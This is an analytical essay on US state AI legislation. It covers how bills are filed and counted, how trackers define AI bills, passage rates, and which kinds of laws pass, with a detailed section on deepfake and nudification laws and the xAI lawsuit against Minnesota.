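# What State AI Bills Show About How Legislators See AI Risk

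## How state AI bills are made and counted

Most American statutes on artificial intelligence (AI) come from the states. *From Proposal to Passage*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on privacy and technology, lists 27 state measures from 2023 to 2025 that bear on AI businesses, and one federal law. Many more bills failed. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running list by MultiState, a firm that tracks state bills for paying clients, shows fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023 and 1,208 in 2025. Their subjects include deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that pass as real people or events), chatbots that teenagers confide in, software that screens job applicants, and the possibility that a very capable model could help someone cause mass death.

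State AI bills are an imperfect record of which harms legislators expect. If far more legislators write bills about deepfakes than about mass death, they may think deepfakes are the likelier danger, but they file bills for other reasons too. The number of bills on any subject also depends on who counts them and by what rule. Both problems begin with how a legislature handles a bill.

### From filing to adjournment

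Suppose a New York state senator wants every school district to adopt a written policy on pupils' use of AI chatbots. The senator's staff ask the legislature's drafting office for a text, or adapt one that somebody else has supplied, and file it. Filing a bill before the session opens is called prefiling. An old count by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) found that 78 of the 99 state legislative chambers allowed it, so that clerks could finish the paperwork early and committees could start work in the first week. Prefiling helps explain why so many AI bills appear early in the year. According to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026), legislators in 19 states had already filed more than 150 by 13 January.

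Meanwhile, a member of the State Assembly, New York's other chamber, files the same text there. This filing, called a companion bill, saves time because both chambers can work on the proposal at once.

Each chamber sends its copy to a committee, and many bills get no further. The chair can leave a bill off the agenda until the session ends. MultiState notes that most bills stall rather than lose a vote, which makes it hard to tell when one is dead. Many states also have short sessions. New Mexico's lasted 30 days in 2026, according to MultiState's calendar, though Pennsylvania's legislature sits all year.

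If the committee approves the school bill, the full chamber votes on it, and the other chamber must then pass the same text. Sponsors often make large concessions along the way. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025 started as a broad bill on "high-risk" AI systems. The state Senate passed a version cut back mainly to transparency rules, but it did not become law (Gluck, Do and Rice, *The State of State AI*, 2025).

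A bill that passes the legislature goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. A party that holds the governorship and both chambers has a trifecta, and its members' bills become law more easily than the other party's. Virginia had no trifecta in 2025, and its Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the Democratic legislature's bill on discrimination by automated systems. Governors sometimes veto their own party's bills too. Democrats had a trifecta in California in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a Democratic senator's safety bill for the most capable AI models. Governors can also bargain over the text. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the same subject, on condition that an amendment would make it nearly identical to the statute California adopted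 after the SB 1047 veto.

A bill that has not passed by the end of the year's session dies, unless the state lets it carry over into the second year of a two-year session. MultiState counted 44 states entering a second year in 2026, 23 of which let bills carry over. Of the other six states, New Jersey and Virginia began new two-year sessions that year, and Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd years. Some states attach conditions to carry-over. In California, a bill has to pass its first chamber by 31 January of the second year, as California Globe's *The Return of Carryover Bills* explains.

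These rules distort the counts. When a sponsor pursues the same idea for two years, it counts as one bill in a state with carry-over but two in a state without it, because the sponsor has to file again. A law can also be counted in a different year from the one in which it was signed. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes two laws that Virginia's governor signed in 2024, because they belonged to the state's 2025 session.

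Companion bills cause a larger distortion. MultiState counts a New York pair as two bills when legislators introduce it and as one law when it passes. Suppose legislators file 100 proposals, each as a pair, and ten become law. The passage rate is 10% if one counts proposals and 5% if one counts filings. MultiState discloses this method and says it uses it for simplicity, but the problem matters more in New York because legislators there file so many bills.

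### What it costs to file a bill

Introducing a bill takes very little in most states. MultiState (2024) counted 246,405 state bills on all subjects in the 2023–24 sessions, including 24,284 in New York and 812 in Alaska. That is about 114 bills over two years for each of New York's 213 legislators, partly because of companion bills, and 13 or 14 for each of Alaska's 60. On average, fewer than 15% of state bills become law, according to MultiState, and legislators know this when they file.

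About a quarter of legislatures limit how many bills a member may introduce, according to Capitol Weekly's *A quick look at limits on bill introductions*. Supporters of limits want more time for serious legislation, while opponents think they infringe a member's right to propose laws. The Montana Legislature lets members request as many drafts as they like until 5 December before a regular session, and seven after that. The Mountain States Policy Center, drawing on NCSL's research, gives Colorado's limit as five bills a year and the Florida House's as six a session, with exceptions. An AI bill in Colorado therefore uses up a fifth of its sponsor's ordinary allowance for the year, while a sponsor in New York gives up some staff time. The Colorado bill is better evidence that someone cares about the issue, but no tracker weights its count to reflect this.

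A legislator who expects a bill to fail may still file it to appeal to voters. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, thought the 2026 midterm elections might bring more "messaging bills", which give candidates something to talk about in stump speeches even if they fail. They expected many of these to concern AI and children. A bill may also be meant to please a particular group. Oregon's HB 2748, which bars anything that is not human from using certain nursing titles, has an obvious appeal to nurses, though it did pass. Some failed bills turn out to have been trial runs. After Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Wiener returned the next year with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

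An introduced bill is weak evidence of what its sponsor believes, but better evidence of what the sponsor thinks other people worry about. If legislators introduce many such bills across many states, a good many voters, donors or campaigners probably do worry.

Laws take much more effort than introductions, but they include only the bills that survived, and organized opposition is a large part of what stops the rest. Legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills against algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment or effect produced by software that makes decisions about people) in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues found that all of them failed. Gluck and colleagues describe industry and free-market advocates warning that such broad laws would stifle innovation. Somebody who looked only at laws would conclude that state legislators had hardly noticed the problem. It helps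 to look at both, because introductions exaggerate worries that are easy to voice, while laws leave out the ones that powerful groups dispute.

### Who keeps the lists

A tracker is an organization's running list of bills on a subject, with its own rule for what to include. In March 2026, NCSL's tracker listed just over 800 AI bills for that year's sessions, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). MultiState's page listed 1,561, according to a copy the Longterm Wiki saved that month. Bills carried over from 2025 may explain some of the gap, but much of it is probably due to differences in what each organization counts as an AI bill.

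MultiState's definition is the broadest of the main ones. The firm follows legislation for hundreds of clients with different interests, and its AI list includes any bill they might want to know about. The list covers self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees, budget items that fund AI investment or teaching, and "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of computing power from regulation. Some of these bills promote AI and have nothing to do with harm. MultiState explains this on the page, but people who quote the number tend to leave it out. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, cited "1,200" state AI bills in arguing that the states were each taking a different approach. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied with MultiState's own finding that only 26 of the laws enacted by late 2025 regulated AI companies.

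Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reviewed the bills behind an earlier version of this claim in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025). He judged that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirement on AI developers. Another reader would draw the lines somewhat differently and get somewhat different percentages, but their judgments would have to be very different for the headline figure to be a good measure of regulation.

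NCSL works for the state legislatures. It describes its job as nonpartisan research and training for legislators and their staff, along with lobbying for the states in Washington (NCSL 2025). Its tracker also covers the District of Columbia and US territories, which MultiState's fifty-state totals leave out. Users can also count a subset of the bills. For example, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan cite 589 private-sector AI bills from NCSL for 2025, when its full list had more than 1,000.

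The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) counts more narrowly, including only bills that would create work for companies that build or use AI. It found 210 in 2025. Its report, by Gluck and colleagues, leaves out bills that mention AI in passing, changes to criminal law, and bills on elections, housing, agriculture, workforce investment and public education. Leaving out criminal law removes many of the deepfake bills. About 30% of the 210 bills concern government use of AI, and FPF includes them because an agency's rules are likely to bind the firms that sell to it.

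New York University's Center on Technology Policy publishes a report each December on the technology laws that states have enacted. Because it leaves out bills that failed, its totals cannot be used to calculate a passage rate. It also sorts laws by technology, so a reader looking at one category can easily miss related laws in another. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that by 1 July 2026 the center had counted 109 new AI laws and, in a separate category, 28 data center laws. A reader who considers data centers an AI issue would add the two.

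The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, and Brown University built a dataset by applying rules to the text of bills, described in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to study themes and copied wording, and needed a sample that a computer could assemble. They searched Open States, a public database of legislation, for several dozen terms such as "facial recognition", "language model" and "deep fake". They included any bill that contained "artificial intelligence" or a phrase like "automated decision". Other bills needed at least four matches, or enough matches for their length. The researchers then dropped bills with "budget", "fiscal" or "appropriation" in the title, as well as Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish. That left 1,804 bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, of which 240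 were federal.

Searching for "AI" alone would not have worked, partly because "ai" is a word in Hawaiian and "AI/AN" stands for American Indian and Alaska Native. The sample still includes some odd entries, such as a Texas resolution congratulating a high-school team on winning an agricultural contest and a Virginia bill about clergy visiting hospital patients during a health emergency. The Virginia bill was probably included because bills there reprint the section of code they amend, and the section on hospitals already contains a definition that mentions artificial intelligence. Virginia legislators could therefore add to the count of AI bills without knowing it by filing a bill on almost any aspect of hospital licensing.

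Smaller trackers add more rules about which bills to count. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists only private-sector bills that apply across industries. The University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* separates "core" bills, whose main subject is AI, from "adjacent" ones, in which AI is a tool within some other policy. That seems sensible, since it keeps marginal cases visible without mixing them in with the core bills. The choice of rule greatly affects the yearly count. For 2025, published counts of new AI laws run from FPF's 20, some of which still awaited a governor's signature, to the 219 that the Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported.

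MultiState would count the New York school bill twice when the two members file it, and once if it passes. NCSL would almost certainly list it, since AI is its whole subject. FPF would leave it out as a public education bill, though it might include a version that put duties on the companies selling chatbots to schools. The IAPP would leave it out because the bill covers a single sector. NYU would record it only if the governor signed it.

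Whether the ACLU and Brown researchers counted the bill would depend on how it was drafted. They would include it, and presumably its companion, if it used "artificial intelligence" even once. If the senator's staff wrote "chatbot" throughout, the bill would need about four uses of the word, or fewer in a very short text. If the staff wrote "automated tutoring software" instead, the researchers would not count it. If the legislature put the same policy into its annual budget bill, with some money for teacher training, the researchers would exclude it under their rule on titles, but MultiState would probably count it.

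## How many bills become law, and which kinds

States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Bills multiplied faster than laws. MultiState saw fewer than 200 in 2023, 634 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, and by March 2026 MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) already had 1,561 from 45 states. (Another page on the firm's site gives 635 bills for 2024 and 145 laws for 2025. The differences are too small to matter here.)

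That makes the passage rate 15.6% in 2024 and 11.9% in 2025. Legislators filed 574 more bills in 2025 than in 2024, and 45 more became law. That is about 8 additional laws for every 100 additional bills, half the 2024 rate. MultiState says that fewer than 15% of state bills become law on average. This figure is only an upper limit, but it suggests that AI bills pass at about the same rate as other bills. The totals don't suggest that legislatures are unusually eager or reluctant to pass AI bills.

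Part of the fall in the passage rate from 2024 to 2025 may come from the calendar. Most states began a two-year session in 2025, so where bills carry over, one that stalled that year could still pass in 2026. Those states were ending a session in 2024, and some of that year's 99 laws may have been introduced in 2023. But Texas, which has no regular session in even years, passes an unusually large share of its AI bills, which should have raised the 2025 rate. Some of the fall is probably real, because the number of bills nearly doubled in a year without a matching increase in committee hearing time.

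The 2026 rate will probably be lower again. MultiState's 2026 summaries cover particular states and subjects but don't total the year's laws, so the best count comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Brennen, its director, reports 109 AI laws from 29 states by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 from 39 states by the same date in 2025. The center counted 159 laws for all of 2025, so about three quarters had been enacted by July. If 2026 follows the same pattern, it will end with roughly 143. MultiState counted about a tenth fewer laws than NYU in 2025, so its total for 2026 might be 130, or some 8% of the bills it had listed by March.

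That rough sum uses two organizations' numbers and assumes that the second half of 2026 went like the second half of 2025. California's governor signed a batch of AI bills by the 30 September deadline, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026), and New York's governor had until the end of the year to decide on several more.

### Other trackers, other rates

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), using its narrower rule, found 20 successes among 210 bills in 2025, or 9.5%. The 210 includes measures that deal only with government's own use of AI, but the 20 does not, as Gluck and colleagues explain in a footnote. FPF's chart puts 14.6% of the 210 under government use and about 30% under a wider government theme, which seems to add task forces and public investment. Excluding the government-use bills from the 210 raises the rate to 11%, and excluding the whole government theme raises it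 to nearly 14%.

Close to 10% of the AI bills on NCSL's list became law. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports more than 1,000 bills in 2025 and roughly 100 laws, enacted in 38 states. The count of 38 states may be from midyear, because NYU counted 39 enacting states by July 2025 and 46 by December.

| Tracker | Period | AI bills | AI laws | Passage rate |
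|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% |
| NCSL, from Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | 2025 | over 1,000 | about 100 | about 10% |
| FPF, from Gluck and colleagues | 2025, to October | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |
| NYU, from Brennen | 2025 | no count | 159 | none |
| NYU, from Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | no count | 109 | none |

The choice of tracker changes the passage rate much less than it changes the number of laws. MultiState has almost six times as many bills as FPF for 2025, but their passage rates are within a few points of each other. Combining one tracker's laws with another's bills distorts the rate. For example, dividing NYU's 159 laws by FPF's 210 bills gives 76%. A single tracker's published rate can also be wrong. MultiState's interim report of November 2025 gave the passage rate as 10%, but 136 laws from 1,136 bills is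 12%.

### What the laws of 2025 require

MultiState sorted the 144 laws of 2025 mainly by whom they bind. The largest group, 67 laws or 46%, restricts making and spreading deepfakes. These bills pass readily, partly because many extend existing criminal offenses. Another 28 laws put specific duties on private developers (the organizations that build AI systems) or deployers (those that use them in their business). Of the rest, 22 bind only public bodies and 27 require nothing of anyone, such as a Connecticut law allowing tests of self-driving vehicles.

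About four in five of the 2025 laws make little or no change to AI companies' obligations. The laws that pass usually target people who misuse AI tools. The simplest example is Utah's AI Policy Act, which makes clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud.

The groups overlap slightly. Texas' SB 441, for example, gives websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request. This puts a duty on businesses, but MultiState describes the law among the deepfake laws and omits it from its list of laws with duties for developers and deployers, so the figure of 28 is slightly low.

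MultiState published that list in November 2025, when it had 26 entries. Four put broad duties on developers, including California's SB 53, which covers frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). Six more applied to developers but dealt only with companion chatbots or with AI that poses as a health professional. Only one put a broad duty on deployers, and it extended the life of an existing Utah law. The other fifteen each covered deployers in one line of business, five of them in health care. California's AB 578 makes food delivery platforms give customers a way to reach a person, and Nevada's AB 325 stops utilities from letting AI decide whether to cut off service in an emergency. California passed eight of the 26 and Texas four.

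The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, one of those four, became much narrower before it reached the governor. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, introduced it with extensive duties for private companies. The final text applies many of those duties only to the public sector, leaving private deployers with some prohibitions and transparency rules. MultiState still counts the act among the laws that regulate companies, so a tally of such laws will overstate how much they require of companies in practice.

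### Governments' own AI, and study groups

A legislature probably meets less resistance when it regulates state agencies than when it regulates companies, since it already controls the agencies' budgets and doesn't have to win over an industry. Trackers disagree about how many such laws exist because they define the category differently. MultiState counts 22 laws that bind only the public sector. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, reviews 276 AI laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. It places 85 of them, from 34 states, in a category that also includes committees and task forces. The memo's categories overlap, so a law can appear in several.

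Some of these laws address a fairly specific concern. California's SB 524 requires police to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report. In 2023, Montana became the first state to require a warrant before police use facial recognition data. A New York law requires agencies to disclose their AI tools and bars them from using AI to replace public employees or get around collective bargaining agreements. Virginia and Utah require a qualified person to review certain legal decisions that draw on an AI system's recommendation. A Kansas law prohibits state use of AI controlled by a foreign adversary and names the Chinese company DeepSeek.

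Other laws promote the use of AI in government. Kansas also paid for consultants to study how AI could find savings in state agencies, and Montana funded new state computer systems that use it. Hayden found AI money in 43 budget and spending laws from 28 states, including $3.5 million from North Carolina for university research. In 2026 Arizona legislators advanced a measure telling agencies to look for places to use AI. A high number of laws on government use therefore does not by itself show a high level of concern. One would have to read each law to know whether its sponsor wanted more or less AI in government.

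Study laws are even harder to interpret. They typically set up a task force or committee, or assign a question to an existing body, and ask for recommendations. According to Hayden, 22 states have created such groups for government AI or for particular industries, and the groups often start by listing the AI that agencies already use. California, Delaware and North Dakota set up committees on AI in schools. At least eight states have gone further by setting standards for AI in education or requiring education departments, universities or school boards to write policies, much like the imaginary New York school bill.

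Laws that commission studies cost little and postpone difficult choices, which is useful when a legislature is divided. The clearest example is Virginia, which enacted HB 797 the year after its governor vetoed a bill on automated discrimination. HB 797 directs a joint commission to study whether independent organizations could check AI systems against best practice, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). More oddly, Tennessee made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI for certain kinds of emotional companionship, and in the same session passed SB 1700, which commissions a study of how to regulate chatbots.

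A study law can thus be what remains of a tougher bill, in which case it is decent evidence of concern. It can also be a way to promote the industry, like Mississippi's task force, which exists to recommend policies that support innovation and business. MultiState includes both kinds in its group of 27 laws without mandates, so someone would need to sort those laws again before using them to measure what legislators fear.

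### Which subjects pass, and where

The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), by the student-led research group Project Navigate, sorts NCSL's list of 2025 bills by theme. Five themes covered just over half of the bills. The largest, at 20%, was public-sector governance, meaning how government buys, uses and oversees AI.

The brief gives the number of bills in each theme and names the states that passed the most. Dividing the laws passed in those states by the total number of bills gives a minimum passage rate for each theme, since the count may leave out laws from lower-ranked states.

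| Theme | Bills in 2025 | Laws in the states named | Minimum passage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector governance | 223 | 25 | 11% |
| Consumer protection | 113 | 10 | 9% |
| Transparency and labeling | 91 | 14 | 15% |
| Child safety | 72 | 17 | 24% |
| Biometrics and deepfakes | 64 | 18 | 28% |

The two smallest themes have the highest rates, at least twice the overall rate. The figure for public-sector governance is the least reliable, because the brief names only five states for it, each with at least four laws, and states with three or fewer could add substantially to the total. The consumer protection figure is probably close to complete, because its list includes states with only one law. If so, bills that apply the ordinary law on deceptive business practices to AI became law at a lower rate than bills about children or deepfakes, even though they rely on rules that businesses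 already know.

The theme totals can also mislead. MultiState counted 67 deepfake *laws* in 2025, more than the 64 *bills* the students put under biometrics and deepfakes together. This is probably because the students gave each bill one theme, so a bill on sexual deepfakes of children could go under child safety and one on campaign advertisements under transparency. The public-sector governance theme covers more than government use, which accounts for only 110 of its 223 bills. Another 46 are about education. Counting government use alone lowers the much-quoted 20% to about 10%.

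The sharpest contrast among the states is between New York and Texas. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa report that New York considered 76 bills in the five themes and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. The brief lists 11 Texas laws, or 27% of the bills considered there. For New York, it lists one law on consumer protection and one on transparency, and the state also passed the law on agencies' AI tools.

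Some of this gap comes from counting companion bills separately. If every New York bill had a companion in the other chamber, the 76 bills would be 38 proposals. New York legislators can also file freely and try again the next year, so they have less reason to hold back a bill that has little chance. A Texas sponsor who misses the regular session waits two years for the next one, so sponsors there may focus on bills that can pass. That is a guess, but it would fit the pattern within Texas, where legislators introduced 12 transparency bills and, judging by the brief's list, passed none.

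According to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, Democratic-leaning coastal states tend to write rules about process, such as risk reporting, while more conservative states target particular harms, such as the sexual exploitation of children. Texas' laws on deepfakes and child safety fit this pattern reasonably well, but five of its 11 laws are about public-sector governance, which is largely a matter of process. California appears in all five lists, with 18 laws, so a Democratic state can also turn many bills into law. In 2026, according to MultiState, California's legislature considered 96 AI bills and passed fewer than half through both chambers. Even a third would be nearly three times the national rate for 2025, though the governor could still veto some of those bills.

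### The patchwork dispute

The Trump administration has used these totals to argue for preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. David Sacks cites 1,200 bills, but Hayden counts only 33 laws that regulate developers or deployers specifically, 12% of the 276 enacted from 2023 to 2025, and they come from 12 states. Hayden also argues that the laws have much in common, including an emphasis on transparency, safety and human judgment, and so amount to an emerging consensus that a federal law could copy.

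Hayden's exact number is open to question. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 27 laws in 14 states over the same three years, including some that affect companies only indirectly. MultiState lists 26 laws from 13 states for 2025 alone, so Hayden must have left out some of them. Whichever list is used, the total through the end of 2025 is a few dozen.

The claim of consensus is weaker, because states can share a worry and still write different rules, as some of Hayden's examples show. Three states had specific protections for minors who use chatbots. Texas required certain websites to verify users' ages, but the chatbot laws in California and New Hampshire did not.

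Industry groups complain that AI laws differ from state to state. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, counted more than 1,500 bills in 45 states in the 2026 sessions, though its argument does not depend on that number. It argues that inconsistency is a bigger problem for startups than any single rule, because a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. The 2026 chatbot laws are the best evidence for this. Oregon lets injured people sue, Georgia covers chatbots built into other products, and Washington requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond when users express thoughts of self-harm. CCIA (2026), the trade association for computer and communications firms, similarly argued on 1 December that differences in definitions and enforcement raise compliance costs.

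Hayden's figures stop at the end of 2025, and states have since passed more laws that bind companies. Brennen counted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, most of which impose duties on operators. These alone would raise Hayden's count of 33 by about two fifths. Complying with a dozen laws that differ in detail could well be expensive for a small firm, and more expensive than the national share of 12% suggests, because California and New York are among the states that passed them.

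Engine's case is less convincing where the states agree. New York amended its law on frontier models to match California's, and Illinois then adopted most of the same text and added outside audits. Engine acknowledges that these states now share a template but objects that rules written for the largest developers also affect the startups that build on their models. This objection is to the content of the rules, so a uniform federal law with the same content would not resolve it.

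Neither side rejects federal law in principle. CCIA wants "a consistent national approach". Hayden accepts preemption as a normal part of American government but objects to the broad version that technology companies have sought, because earlier drafts would probably have overridden state rules on social media too. The memo instead favors a proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers.

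## Deepfakes

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state laws on deepfakes in 2019. Virginia added faked pictures to its ban on sharing intimate images without consent, and Texas made it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate. By the end of 2024, legislators in 48 states had introduced at least one bill on deepfakes, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025). Most of the 319 bills it analyzed dealt with politics or sexual images. Almost every state now has a law like Virginia's, while laws on election deepfakes have faced vetoes and lawsuits.

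### How often they pass

Deepfakes account for 47% of the AI laws that MultiState counted for 2025 (67 of 144) but a smaller share of bills. Pham and colleagues classified 497 of the 1,564 state bills in their sample (32%) as concerning synthetic content and generative AI. Taken at face value, the two shares imply that deepfake bills pass about one and a half times as often as the average AI bill.

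The two figures count different things, though. The 32% is a share of bills introduced from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, and the 47% is a share of laws from 2025 alone. The researchers' synthetic content category is also broader than MultiState's deepfake category, which covers only restrictions on making and spreading deepfakes. The researchers include, for example, a New York bill that would make AI companies attach data about an image's origin. They also let one bill belong to several categories, so their shares add up to more than 100%. Synthetic content makes up 27% of the 1,870 state entries across their seven categories. Counting only deepfakes, and counting each bill once, would lower the 32% and widen the gap. The difference in dates could widen or narrow the gap.

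Public Citizen's *Tracker*, kept by a consumer advocacy group, lists state bills on election deepfakes. By my count, 42 of its 189 entries had become law as of 15 June 2026, or 22%. Some entries are drafts, or bills that sponsors folded into others, so the rate for separate proposals is probably higher. When Public Citizen launched a second list, for sexual deepfakes, it reported 136 proposals, with laws in 23 states and nearly 30 bills still pending. At least 17% of those proposals had therefore become law, or about 22% excluding the pending bills. The rates for both kinds of deepfake bills are higher than MultiState's rate for all AI bills in either 2024 or 2025.

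### Sexual images

Most of the deepfake laws deal with sexually explicit images. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), from an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 64 deepfake laws between January and 10 July 2025. Of these, 42 dealt with such images, 9 put rules on technology companies and 8 dealt with political messages.

Sponsors of these bills usually build on existing laws. Most states already had a law against selling or distributing pornographic images of people without their consent, and MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* notes that legislators could amend it to mention deepfakes. California's SB 926 works this way, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*, while Louisiana wrote separate statutes. Ilana Beller, who leads Public Citizen's work on deepfakes, told the Florida television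 station WFTV that many of the new laws update existing ones on revenge porn and child pornography.

An amendment like this requires little of a legislature, because police and prosecutors already enforce the offense and the state needs no new agency. The harm is easy to explain because it involves a specific victim, often a girl at a local high school, and a specific person who made or shared the image. Nobody has to be persuaded that the conduct is wrong. The obvious defendants are also individuals without lobbyists, which helps explain why bills that would put duties on companies have been harder to pass.

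The number of states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, by Ballotpedia's count. MultiState counted 48 in June 2026. These totals overstate how much the states agree, because they combine laws on images of adults with laws on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. In January 2026, Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 46 states, of which only 18 had covered both. Penalties and victims' ability to sue also vary by state, according to MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026).

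Congress acted on the same problem in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The act also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's notice, a duty that took effect a year later. It leaves state laws in place. As Rosen (2025) points out, it gives victims no right to sue, so those who want damages still depend largely on state law.

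### From the person to the tool

Criminal law works badly when the person who made the image is anonymous, lives abroad or is a young teenager. The image also stays online while the case proceeds. Texas' SB 441 addresses this by requiring websites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a request. Florida and Utah also have removal requirements, and the federal deadline is now shorter than Texas'.

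California's AB 621, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, lets victims sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, wants firms that are "indirectly part of the ecosystem" to help solve the problem, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. It also reports that 47 attorneys general wrote to search engines and payment companies asking them to do more against such images.

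Minnesota went further in 2026 by banning the tool. The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudification" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that was not in the original picture of an identifiable person. The result has to be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe it. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not let users nudify images with it, or do so for them, and nobody may advertise such a service. The ban exempts software that requires substantial skill from the user, which presumably protects ordinary photo editors.

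The person in the picture can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and that money goes to groups that help crime victims.

The statute does not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so a tracker that relied on that phrase would miss one of the strictest AI laws in the country.

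Minnesota's legislature passed its ban on AI nudification by 197 votes to 1 across the two chambers, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Victims had testified in committee, FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1* (2026) reports. So deepfake bills can pass even when they target companies. Legislators were willing to threaten technology firms with very large penalties when the victims were sympathetic enough.

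xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect on 1 August. Its image generator, Grok Imagine, was an obvious target. The company argued that the ban was too broad and restricted speech because of its content. It said the law might reach pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, and that a business whose users made 100,000 forbidden images could owe $50 billion, as TechSpot reported. The sum is right at the maximum penalty, though no court would have to impose the maximum. Minnesota replied, in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, that legislatures "are not powerless to stop the tools" that produce these images.

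Judge Donovan Frank refused twice to block the law. In September Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue, but called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later, according to MPR News (2026). By then xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota, according to Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is hard to tell which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges.

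In *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, MultiState had warned that regulating access to software, instead of unlawful conduct, could bring a First Amendment challenge. Unlike a law against sharing fake nude pictures, which punishes an act that injures somebody, Minnesota's law applies before anyone has shared anything and holds the company responsible for what its users do. The best argument for it is that a tool that works as the statute describes has few innocent uses. xAI prefers to hold the users responsible. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), xAI says Grok has "rigorous protections" and has begun suing people who allegedly evade them.

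### Election content

Election deepfake laws also start with an identifiable victim, usually a candidate shown saying or doing something that never happened. But legislators had no equivalent of the revenge-porn statutes to amend. American law broadly protects false political statements, and candidates who object to a lie mostly have to answer it or sue for defamation.

States regulate election deepfakes mainly by requiring a disclaimer or banning them outright. Many of the laws apply only for a period before the vote, often 90 days. NCSL counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, and 28 of them required disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a label.

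The article, by Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver, compares two laws from 2026. Louisiana requires a clear warning on campaign ads that use AI to depict a candidate falsely, but ads with the warning can keep running. The law doesn't cover candidates for federal office. Anyone who damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters by leaving out the warning can face a fine of up to $2,000 and two years in prison.

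Maryland's law makes no exception for labeled deepfakes, but it requires prosecutors to prove much more. The defendant must have knowingly or recklessly produced materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. The defendant must also have caused or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition. A misleading video about a candidate may not meet these requirements. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

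California's AB 2839 let any person sue for damages over an election deepfake. Judge John Mendez blocked it in October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom signed it, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and that most of it worked as "a hammer instead of a scalpel", as Fortune (2024) reported. He struck the law down in August 2025. That month he also struck down AB 2655, which would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The AB 2655 ruling rested on Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, so it leaves largely open whether a state may punish the person who made the deepfake.

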